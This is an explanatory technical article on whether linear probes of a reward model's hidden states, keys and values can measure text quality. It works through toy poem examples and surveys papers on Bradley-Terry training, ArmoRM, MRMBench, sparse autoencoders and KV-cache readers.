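# Reading value from a reward model's hidden states, and where linear probes fail

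## Hidden states, reward models and probes

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score for a piece of text instead of generating more text. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers and use the score as a proxy for what people would choose. While computing the score, the model produces a series of intermediate vectors (lists of numbers) called hidden states, which researchers can record and study. They often do this with a linear probe, a weighted sum that turns a vector into one number, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

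Suppose a reward model scores two short poems about winter, giving 1.8 to the first and 1.1 to the second. Someone then proposes to ignore the scores and judge which poem is better from the vectors the model computed along the way. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) makes a related proposal. It points out that a reward model can give nearly the same score to answers that clearly differ in meaning, and proposes using the vector just before the final score as well as the score itself. Its method moves the scores of answers closer together when their vectors are close. Reward models are also already used to score writing quality. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) applies one, which other researchers had trained on annotated paragraphs, to news articles.

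Judging the proposal about the poems takes some vocabulary, starting with where the vectors come from.

### From a sentence to vectors

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces them with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector in a table and, in the simplest design, adds a second vector for the token's position. Each vector had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and has 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At this stage the vector for "it" contains no information about the chicken, because the table entry for "it" is the same in every sentence.

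The vectors then go through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part adds its result to the vector. After layer 20, the vector for "it" is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all 20 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector after a given layer is also called a hidden state.

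Attention brings information from one token to another. From each token's vector it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three matrices that the model learned in training. To update "it", the layer compares the query of "it" with the key of every token up to and including "it": it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives one number per token. It divides these numbers by the square root of the key's length, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then adds up the value vectors with those weights:

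output for "it" = sum over tokens j of (weight on j) × (value vector of j)

If "chicken" has weight 0.5 and "road" has weight 0.4, most of the information passed to "it" comes from those two words. Another matrix brings the result back to full length, and the layer adds it to the hidden state of "it". A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

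The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), sets every negative number to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the old length. Setting negatives to zero lets the network do things that no weighted sum can do, such as responding when two features occur together and staying at zero when only one does.

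In language models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state of "it" therefore can't reflect the later word "tired". It may represent both the chicken and the road, and that ambiguity remains through every layer. If the sentence had ended in "too wide", where "it" means the road, the hidden states at "it" would have been exactly the same. Only the hidden states from "tired" onwards can combine information from both words. Similarly, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text of a poem, which is why a reward model normally computes its score there.

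### Reward models and LLM judges

To produce text, an ordinary language model takes the last token's final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives the probabilities for the next token. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains how developers make a reward model out of this: they replace the matrix, which outputs some 50,000 numbers, with one that outputs a single number, and then train the result on human preferences. In *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, the formula is

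r = w·h_last + b

where h_last is the hidden state of the last token, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The vector w is the reward head. Because training only compares answers to the same prompt, a score of −7 isn't bad in itself, and only the difference between two scores has a meaning.

Developers mostly use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this method into collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and then training the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists other uses: keeping the highest-scoring of several generated answers ("best-of-N sampling"), filtering training data by score, and automated red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly.

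An LLM judge does a similar job with no new output layer. It is a language model prompted to evaluate something and answer in words. The prompt in *S2J* (2025) contains a question with two answers and instructs the model to give a short explanation followed by a verdict, A or B, disregarding the order and length of the answers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge receives one text at a time, with the definition of a quality such as a measure of creativity, and returns a grade from 1 to 5 with a justification of at most 30 words. People use judges to compare systems, rank models and produce preference data for training. A judge is a transformer, like a reward model, so researchers can read its hidden states in the same way.

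### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

from a hidden state h. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leaves the model itself frozen.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1, 3) at the end of the first poem and (2, 4, 1) at the end of the second, and a probe fitted to human readers' choices has weights w = (0.5, 1, 0.5) and constant b = −2. The first poem then scores 0.5×2 + 1×1 + 0.5×3 − 2 = 1.5, and the second scores 0.5×2 + 1×4 + 0.5×1 − 2 = 3.5. The second poem scores higher because its middle number is larger. The constant b is the same for every poem, so it doesn't affect which of two poems scores higher. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state in that direction raises its score.

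The reward head uses the same formula. Suppose it has the weights (0.5, 0, 0.35) and the constant −0.25. It then gives the first poem 1.8 and the second 1.1, the scores from the beginning, so the probe and the reward head rank the poems in opposite order even though both compute weighted sums of the same vectors. They differ in how their weights are found. In *CRISP* the developers trained the reward head together with all the layers below it, so the hidden states changed to suit the head, whereas a probe is fitted to hidden states that stay fixed. The distinction is not always clear. The reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) consists of a linear head on an intermediate layer of a frozen model, which effectively makes it a probe.

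Only this last step is linear. The hidden state is a nonlinear function of the text, produced by many layers of attention and feed-forward computation. A linear probe can therefore detect a very complicated property of a poem if the layers have already computed it and represented it along a direction. However, the probe's weight on one number in the hidden state can't depend on the size of another.

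### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" causes a lot of confusion here, because it has two technical meanings besides the everyday one.

In attention, a value is a vector that the model adds up using the attention weights. Models store keys and values in memory so that they don't have to compute them again for each new token. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) averages these stored vectors into a single vector that represents a whole text. This vector is made from values only in the attention sense, so it isn't a measure of how good the text is.

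In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a system can expect from that point on. For a model that has written half a poem, it is the average score of the finished poems the model would go on to write. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a linear probe to estimate this value from a model's hidden states. Reading value from hidden states with a linear probe can therefore mean predicting reward.

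In everyday use, "value" means worth, as in whether the poem is good, matters, or deserves a second reading. From here on, "value" alone has this meaning, and the other two meanings are called "value vector" and "expected reward".

### Score, label and worth

When someone claims that a probe measures which poem is better, there are three things that the probe might be measuring.

One is the reward model's score, which anyone with the model can compute exactly, as often as they like. If a probe on an earlier layer predicts this score well, the researcher has learned something about how the model arrives at its output, but has not yet learned anything about poems.

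Another is the label, a person's choice between two texts. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) interprets a higher score for one answer to mean that the raters who produced the data would be more likely to prefer it. The score is therefore tied to those raters and the instructions they were given. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe how model developers write guidelines for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which crowdworkers then interpret. Two raters may disagree about a pair, and the same rater may choose differently on another day.

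The last is the worth of the text, which no dataset records. Any written judgement of worth, even a very good critic's, is a label, and a probe that fits it is predicting that critic's judgement. Some critics are better guides than others, and a careful reader's label may be strong evidence of worth, but it is still only evidence.

In a comment on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a reader wonders whether ChatGPT's reward model contains a feature as simple as rhyme being good. If it did, because hurried raters tended to pick the poem that rhymed, the score would agree very well with the labels, and a probe could agree with both, even though the better poem in many pairs was the one in free verse.

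The usual metrics measure agreement with whichever of these targets the researcher has chosen. Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs in which the text that the target ranks higher gets the higher number. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn text with a good label gets a higher number than a randomly drawn text with a bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both metrics. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares two orderings of the same texts and is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) define "accuracy" as agreement with a human label, which they regard as noisy. Not every paper is this explicit, and an accuracy of 0.9 against a reward model's own choices is a different finding from 0.9 against people's choices.

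### Decodable, influential, used

Choosing a target still leaves open what a successful probe says about the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims.

Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden state. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) uses "linearly decodable" in this sense and tests for it by fitting w·h + b on 80% of the examples and predicting the rest.

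A hidden state is influential if editing it changes the model's output. To test this, researchers add a vector to the state, remove a direction from it, or copy in activations from a run on a different text (called patching), then check whether the score or verdict changes.

Information is used if the model relied on it to produce its own output, in an ordinary run where nobody edited anything.

The two poems show why none of these can substitute for another. Suppose the middle number of the hidden state tracks rhyme and is 1 for the first poem and 4 for the second. Rhyme is then perfectly decodable from it with a probe, but editing it has no influence on the score because the reward head gives it a weight of zero. The first number is influential because it has a weight of 0.5, so raising it in either poem raises that poem's score. But it was 2 for both poems, so it can't explain why the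 first one scored higher. The whole difference of 0.7 came from the third number.

Anyone can check this by hand with three numbers and one set of weights. In a real model, though, a probe often reads a middle layer, with dozens of layers after it. Those later layers may use the information, ignore it, or recompute it from other tokens, and the probe's weights don't show which. To claim that the model used what the probe found, a researcher needs further experiments on the model's own computation.

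## How a reward model turns a hidden state into a score

### Training on pairs

Most developers turn people's choices between two answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it in this form, where s_A and s_B are the scores of two answers:

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

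If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_A) turns the formula into 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))), which depends only on the gap between the scores. The two winter poems score 1.8 and 1.1, a gap of 0.7, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the first about 67% of the time.

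The loss for a pair is −log P(chosen over rejected). In the example it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average over all pairs. The gradient pushes a pair's two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. For a correctly ranked pair, this is 0.27 at a gap of 1.0 and 0.02 at a gap of 4.0, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it.

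If many people judged the same pair and 73% chose A, the loss would be lowest at a score gap of about 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. Correcting a typo that every rater notices can produce a larger gap than replacing a bad argument with a good one that half of them don't follow.

Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, since 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. The number can even differ from prompt to prompt. If c(x) is any function of the prompt x, then

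(s_A + c(x)) − (s_B + c(x)) = s_A − s_B

and the loss stays the same whatever c is. The scores therefore have no zero point, and the loss doesn't determine whether a poem with a score of 3.0 is better than a recipe with a score of 2.0. A trained model may still end up with sensible offsets, because the same weights score every prompt, but nothing in the loss requires it. This creates a trap for probes. A probe that predicts scores well across many prompts may mostly be predicting c(x), which it could get from the topic of the prompt, and be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

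Giving each answer a single number also forces the answers into a ranking. Suppose raters prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its humour. No three scores can give all of these choices a probability above one half. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes such cycles as a known weakness of Bradley-Terry. Some developers avoid this problem with models that take both answers as input and directly predict which one raters will prefer.

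### The score as a sum over layers

The last token's final hidden state is a running total of everything the layers have added, so the score that the reward head computes from it, r = w·h + b, is a running total too. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, writes it out as

r = w·(first vector) + sum over layers of [w·(attention output) + w·(feed-forward output)] + b

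For a model with 32 layers this gives 65 contributions and a constant, which add up to the score.

The first winter poem has a final hidden state of (2, 1, 3), and the head has weights of (0.5, 0, 0.35) and a constant of −0.25. Suppose the last token's first vector was (0.5, 0, 1), the first layer added (1, 1, 0) and the second layer added (0.5, 0, 2). Weighted by the head, these three vectors contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95 to the score. Their sum plus the constant is 1.8, the poem's score.

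In real models, a final normalisation just before the head divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. The split still works for any particular text if every contribution is divided by this same number, but the number depends on the whole vector. Strictly speaking, the score is therefore linear in the rescaled hidden state. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of w.

With that qualification, the score is linear in the last hidden state because developers chose a linear head. Training then shaped the hidden states to fit that head. A probe on the last hidden state can reproduce the score perfectly by using w as its weights, even if the reward model was trained on random choices. So the score's linearity is not evidence that quality, or even human preference, naturally lies along a direction.

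For an earlier layer the situation is different. If h_k is the last token's hidden state after layer k, then

r = w·h_k + b + w·(everything the later layers add)

The first term is linear in h_k, but the last term generally isn't, because the later layers apply nonlinear functions, such as softmax and ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), to h_k and the hidden states of earlier tokens. Suppose one number in h_k is 1 if a poem rhymes and 0 if it doesn't, and another is 1 if the poem is funny and 0 if it isn't. A later feed-forward layer computes max(0, rhyme + funny − 1), and the head adds the result to the score. This raises the score by 1 for funny rhyming poems and leaves all others unchanged. No weighted sum of the two early numbers can reproduce this. To treat a poem that only rhymes the same as a poem with neither property, the weight on rhyme must be zero. The weight on funny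 must be zero for the same reason, so the sum can't raise the score of poems with both. A linear probe at layer k could still rank the funny rhyming poems highest, and on real texts it might come close to the true score, but only an experiment can show how close.

### Where along the layers the preference appears

Nadaf's *reward lens* applies w and b to the hidden state after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. For the first winter poem, the scores would be 0.35 before the first layer, 0.85 after one layer and 1.8 after two. The idea comes from the logit lens, which does the same with the matrix an ordinary language model uses to produce next-token probabilities.

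For a pair of answers, the lens gives a gap at each layer. Nadaf records the first layer at which this gap reaches half its final size, with the same sign, and expresses it as a fraction of the model's depth. He did this for two open reward models, each with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters: Skywork-Reward, which has an ordinary single head, and ArmoRM, which has 19 heads. He used about 695 pairs per model from RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth for each kind of pair.

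| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, the gap typically doesn't reach half its final size until about layer 29 of 32. This fits with the split into contributions, where the feed-forward part of the last layer was among the ten largest in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf lists, for both models. However, the size of a part's contribution was a poor guide to how the score changed when he patched that part.

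Nadaf interprets the Skywork result as a single preference mechanism that the model assembles near the output. The lens alone can't establish that, because w was fitted only to the last hidden state. If layer 15 represented the preference along another direction, and the last few layers moved it onto w, the lens would show almost nothing before those layers. A probe with its own weights, fitted at layer 15, could find the preference there. So a depth of 0.90 indicates where the preference aligns with w, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

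### ArmoRM and its 19 heads

ArmoRM's depths are harder to interpret because it has no single w. Wang and colleagues built it to make scores easier to explain. They noted that recording only which of two answers is better loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "the second is better". They therefore used datasets that rate each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

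ArmoRM's developers froze a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and used linear regression on a CPU to fit 19 weighted sums of its last hidden state, one for each kind of rating. They call this step linear probing, and ArmoRM's 19 objectives are linear probes of that earlier reward model. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the objectives have a zero point, since a coherence rating of 3 is supposed to mean the same for every prompt.

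A gate then combines the 19 numbers. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers, which reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer starts, and outputs 19 weights that are at least zero and add up to one. A question that invites a dangerous answer can in this way give more weight to safety than a maths problem does. Most of the objectives turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, choosing the multiple so that the remaining correlation is zero on a reference dataset. The final score is

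R = sum over objectives i of g_i(prompt) × (r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity)

where g_i is the gate's weight, r_i the predicted rating and λ_i the multiple. They trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of pairs and left everything else frozen.

For a fixed prompt, R is still a weighted sum of the entries in the answer's last hidden state. But the weights change with the prompt, so no single direction reproduces R for all prompts, even at the last layer. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 weight vectors, leaving out the gate and the verbosity correction. The depths of 0.64 to 0.78 therefore apply to that average and may differ for ArmoRM's actual score.

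The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, by the same researchers, shows how large the difference can be. For a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", the largest coefficient after the correction is 0.20, for code complexity. The second largest in magnitude is −0.11, for verbosity, which has a positive weight in the plain average. It is odd that code complexity matters most for a question about synonyms, which suggests that the gate is using whatever combination predicts choices, whether or not the names fit. The predicted ratings were reasonable. For helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, they were 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, compared with 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 in the dataset.

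The objectives also overlap a great deal. In an informal, unreviewed analysis of 1,600 answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference data, 25 of the 171 pairs of objectives had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the 19 objectives fell into about five groups. Several of the names in that analysis, such as "engagement", aren't among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list, so it is a bad guide to which objectives belong together, though the correlations don't depend on the names. The scores can be correlated even though the weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, because the correlation also depends on the hidden states. For example, if one head uses only the first number of a hidden state and another uses only the second, their weight vectors are at right angles, but if those two numbers rise and fall together from text to text, so do the scores.

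ArmoRM's results are good evidence that a reward model's hidden state contains more information than its score. ArmoRM got 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Both models use the same hidden states, so the original head did not use all the useful information in them. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while performance on easy chat questions fell slightly. Some of the gain must come from the extra labels that Wang and colleagues used for fitting, but new labels can only help if the frozen state contains something that predicts them. The target is still the label, because RewardBench measures agreement with recorded choices.

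### Probing for six kinds of preference

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many reward models in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench. For each model, they froze the weights, took the last token's hidden state from the top layer, and trained a linear classifier to predict a label for one of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels came from two existing datasets of rated answers. The easy version has two classes per property and the hard version has three, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per property.

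GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the better models, averaged 79.6% on the easy version, compared with 75.2% for the baseline on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. No model did well on all six properties. Huo and colleagues compared layers in two of the models and found that the top layer gave the best accuracy.

GPM scored 90.9% on harmlessness, 71.1% on helpfulness and 91.1% on complexity. The complexity score may largely reflect unbalanced classes. Of the 13,875 training examples for complexity, 12,016 are in the "basic" class, so a classifier that always answers "basic" would be right most of the time. Several quite different models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, as one would expect if their classifiers gave the same answer to every example. The harmlessness score is more convincing because its two classes are close to equal in size. The helpfulness classes are only moderately unbalanced,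 so 71.1% is a real but modest result.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model is for RLHF. They trained ten reward models with different amounts of data, used each to train a chatbot, and compared the chatbots' win rates with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench and 0.34 for RewardBench. All ten reward models came from two base models and differed mainly in the amount of training data. More data could improve both the probes and the chatbots, so the correlation might be lower among reward models from different developers.

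In another experiment, they averaged the hidden states of labelled examples in each class. During RLHF, they discarded any answer whose hidden state was far from all of these averages, because they assumed its score was unreliable. The resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. They describe a small distance from a class's average as a sign that the reward model relies on the corresponding property. But distance only measures how similar two hidden states are, so the experiment supports using it to measure confidence more than to explain the score.

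### Splitting the hidden state into features

With probes, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to find the features in a hidden state without labels. It is a small network with two steps. The first turns the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the second rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + constant

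Each d_i is a fixed direction, and each f_i is the strength of that feature in the text. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, give the usual loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty makes the network represent each hidden state with few features, and researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise. They usually interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

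At the last layer, one unit of feature i adds w·d_i to the score, where w is the reward head's weight vector and d_i is the feature's direction. A researcher could therefore rank all features by their effect without running the model again. Nadaf proposed this ranking and gave the formula, but had not yet carried it out. At earlier layers, a feature's effect passes through the nonlinear layers above, so researchers have to remove the feature and run the rest of the model to measure it.

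*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes such an experiment on a reward model based on GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion parameters. Two researchers trained autoencoders at six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and studied the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps in a set of about 155,000. Because removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, they used a linear approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to matter most, then removed those one at a time and measured the actual change in the score.

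Many of the features found were superficial. One responded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for web addresses or repeated text. Putting "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake. The author removed these features and measured the result, which provides evidence that the features influence the score.

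The training labels help explain these features. A reader of the post counted the training pairs in which only one of the two answers contained "https://". People had rejected that answer in 940 pairs and preferred it in 199, so a rule against web addresses agrees with the label in 83% of these pairs. The pattern was much weaker for "I don't know", with 230 rejected and 165 preferred. The author says this reward model is poor at separating chosen from rejected answers, so better models may have better features.

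The explanation was also incomplete. Removing the features related to thanks returned the score to that of the plain answer in only a few test sentences, and for web addresses even removing the five strongest features didn't remove the difference. The autoencoders for later layers had larger reconstruction errors and features that were harder to interpret. The author suspects that the later hidden states of a reward model may not be sums of a few features. If so, the method works worst near the reward head, where the score would be easiest to split into parts.

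Later projects use the same tool for more specific purposes. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in a reward model's hidden states and uses them to find training pairs worth removing or corrupting. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on the features of an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9b-it. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, it selects the ten most prominent features in layer 31 and reports that four of them directly concern whether a statement is correct. Their descriptions are "concluding or summarizing statements", "negation or disagreement", "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Only the last is clearly about truth. The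 second could help on TruthfulQA simply because the correct answer to a question based on a misconception often begins with a denial.

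## Where a probe reads and how it is fitted and checked

Most of the probes so far read the last token's hidden state after the last layer, but a transformer computes many other vectors before that point. Attention keys and values are convenient to read because the model keeps them in memory for every token while it generates text.

### Keys and values as projections of the hidden state

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, write out how a standard transformer computes these vectors. Each layer normalises the hidden state it receives and multiplies the result, n, by fixed matrices:

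k = W_K n and v = W_V n

Suppose a linear probe computes u·v + b from the value vector. Substituting the formula for v gives

u·v + b = u·(W_V n) + b = (W_Vᵀ u)·n + b

where W_Vᵀ is W_V with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is a linear probe on n with the weights W_Vᵀ u. Every linear probe on a value vector is therefore also a linear probe on the normalised hidden state, and the same argument works for keys. Moving from the hidden state to the keys or values of the same token and layer can't give a linear probe any new information.

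The converse fails if the matrix reduces the number of dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, the model underneath ArmoRM, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The model has 8 key and value heads of 128 numbers each, so a token's value vector has only 1,024 numbers. Zhang and colleagues give the same two sizes for Qwen3-8B. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024 maps at least 3,072 independent directions to zero. If two normalised hidden states differ only along those directions, their value vectors are identical, and no probe on the values, linear or not, can distinguish them. Keys and values together have 2,048 numbers, so a probe that reads both still misses at least 2,048 directions.

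The two winter poems can illustrate this if we leave out the normalisation. Their hidden states were (2, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 1). If the value vector consists of the sum of the hidden state's first and third numbers, followed by its middle number, the poems' value vectors are (5, 1) and (3, 4). The earlier probe had weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) and constant −2. It weights the first and third numbers equally, so a probe on the values with weights (0.5, 1) and the same constant reproduces its scores of 1.5 and 3.5. The reward head weights the first and third numbers differently, at 0.5 and 0.35. No probe on the values can reproduce its scores for all texts, because the value vector contains only the sum of those two numbers.

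Normalisation also removes the overall size of the hidden state, which a probe on the raw state could use. Each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output, so the model never computes keys or values from its last hidden state, which is the one the reward head reads in a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that value vectors represented the meaning of sentences better than hidden states did. In one test, they cut long documents in two at a random point, averaged the value vectors in each half, and used the averages to match first halves with second halves. In the deeper layers, this gave the right match more often than averaging hidden states did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the final hidden state mostly represents what the next word will be. For example, the hidden states just before "done" may be similar in "the CEO said the deal was done"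 and "the surgeon said the procedure was done", although the sentences are about different things.

This doesn't contradict the derivation. The matching test compares vectors with no fitted weights, so a direction that varies a lot has a large effect whether or not it is relevant. Multiplying by W_V shrinks some directions and enlarges others, which can improve the comparison. A probe fitted to the hidden states can learn the same adjustment from labels. Averaging doesn't change this, since the average of a layer's value vectors is W_V times the average normalised hidden state.

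With limited labels, a probe on keys or values may still do better than one on hidden states because it has fewer weights to fit. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested whether linear probes could distinguish synthetic records that swap two roles from records that confirm them. Across eight models, probes on keys and values had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.86, compared with 0.49 to 0.78 for matched probes on hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.53, respectively.

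Neither experiment is about text quality. There is very little evidence on whether linear probes of keys or values can measure it, and the derivation gives no reason to expect them to do better than probes of the hidden state at the same token.

### Keys that rotate with position

A further problem with keys is that the stored ones usually vary with the token's position. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the product of a query and a key only through the distance between the two tokens. Software usually stores the keys after this rotation.

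Suppose a pair rotates by 90 degrees per token, and the unrotated key contains the pair (1, 0). At position 0 the stored pair is (1, 0), at position 1 it is (0, 1), and at position 2 it is (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) gets 1, 0 and −1 from the same content. In general, if R_p is the rotation at position p, then

u·(R_p k) = (R_pᵀ u)·k

so a probe with fixed weights u on the rotated key reads a different combination of the original numbers at every position.

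Pairs rotate at very different speeds. In Llama 3, the fastest pair rotates by one radian (57 degrees) per token, while the slowest takes roughly 400,000 tokens to rotate that far. A probe on rotated keys could therefore still work by relying on the slow pairs. But the rotation can also make a token's position readable, and the last token's position is the length of the text, which often correlates with people's preferences. A researcher can avoid both problems by recording keys before the rotation or by undoing it, since the position is known. The model doesn't rotate value vectors.

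### Reading the whole cache

The advantage of the stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, over the last hidden state is that they cover every token. For an answer of 500 tokens, the cache of Llama 3 8B has about 33 million numbers (500 × 32 × 2,048), compared with 4,096 in the last hidden state. A detail in a poem's third line that attention never copied to the last token may still be readable from the cached keys and values of that line's tokens.

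Fitting a separate weight for each of 33 million numbers isn't practical, especially because the count changes with the length of the text. Averaging over tokens solves this but gives every token equal weight. Attention can pool more selectively by comparing a learned query with all the keys and using the resulting weights to average the values. Because these weights depend on the text, the pooled vector is no longer a linear function of the cache, even if the probe applied to it is linear.

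*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader of this kind for solutions to maths problems. The method inserts a special token after a complete or partial solution. At each layer, the token attends to the stored keys and values, and a small network turns its final hidden state into an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the solution is to be correct. The model's own weights stay frozen, but small trainable matrices added to them (a method called LoRA) are active for the special token.

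Qwen3-4B scored 75.4% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, using its most common answer among 128 attempts. Weighting the votes by the new estimates and dropping the less promising half of the attempts raised the score to 83.3%. The reader also outperformed a probe that used only the last layer's hidden states. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this partly to the cache, describing the last hidden state as a lossy summary of the text. But their reader also had the additional trained matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cache.

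*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for a process reward model, which scores partial solutions by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. The paper compares this model with one that was trained on the same data but processes the whole text again. When guiding a search on a set of maths problems with Qwen3-8B, the model that reads the cache reached 67.0% and the other reached 66.6%. For a text of 4,096 tokens, reading the cache took 4.6 milliseconds and processing the text again took 172 milliseconds.

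Kuang and colleagues also argue that the cache has a greater information capacity than the text. But the model computes the cache from the text, so the cache can't contain evidence about correctness that doesn't already follow from the text and the model's weights. Its advantage is that the model has already done much of the computation, so a small reader can judge well with little extra compute. Neither design is a linear probe, and both judge whether a solution is right, which is easier to check than whether a poem is good.

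### Feed-forward layers as memories

Researchers also use "key" and "value" for parts of the feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the fact that such a layer can be written as

output = sum over i of max(0, k_i·h) × v_i

where k_i is a row of the first matrix and v_i a column of the second. Each k_i acts as a pattern, and when the hidden state matches it, the layer adds the corresponding v_i. These keys and values are weights that stay the same for every text, so they can't tell one poem from another. What varies with the text is the strength of each match, max(0, k_i·h), and a probe can read those numbers. They are a nonlinear function of the hidden state, so a linear probe on them can do things that a linear probe on h can't.

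### Choosing a layer and a token

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight places to probe within each layer, including the feed-forward match strengths but not the attention keys and values. They tested nine language models on 24 text classification tasks, averaging the vectors over all tokens and fitting a logistic probe. The usual choice, the hidden state after the last layer, was never the best.

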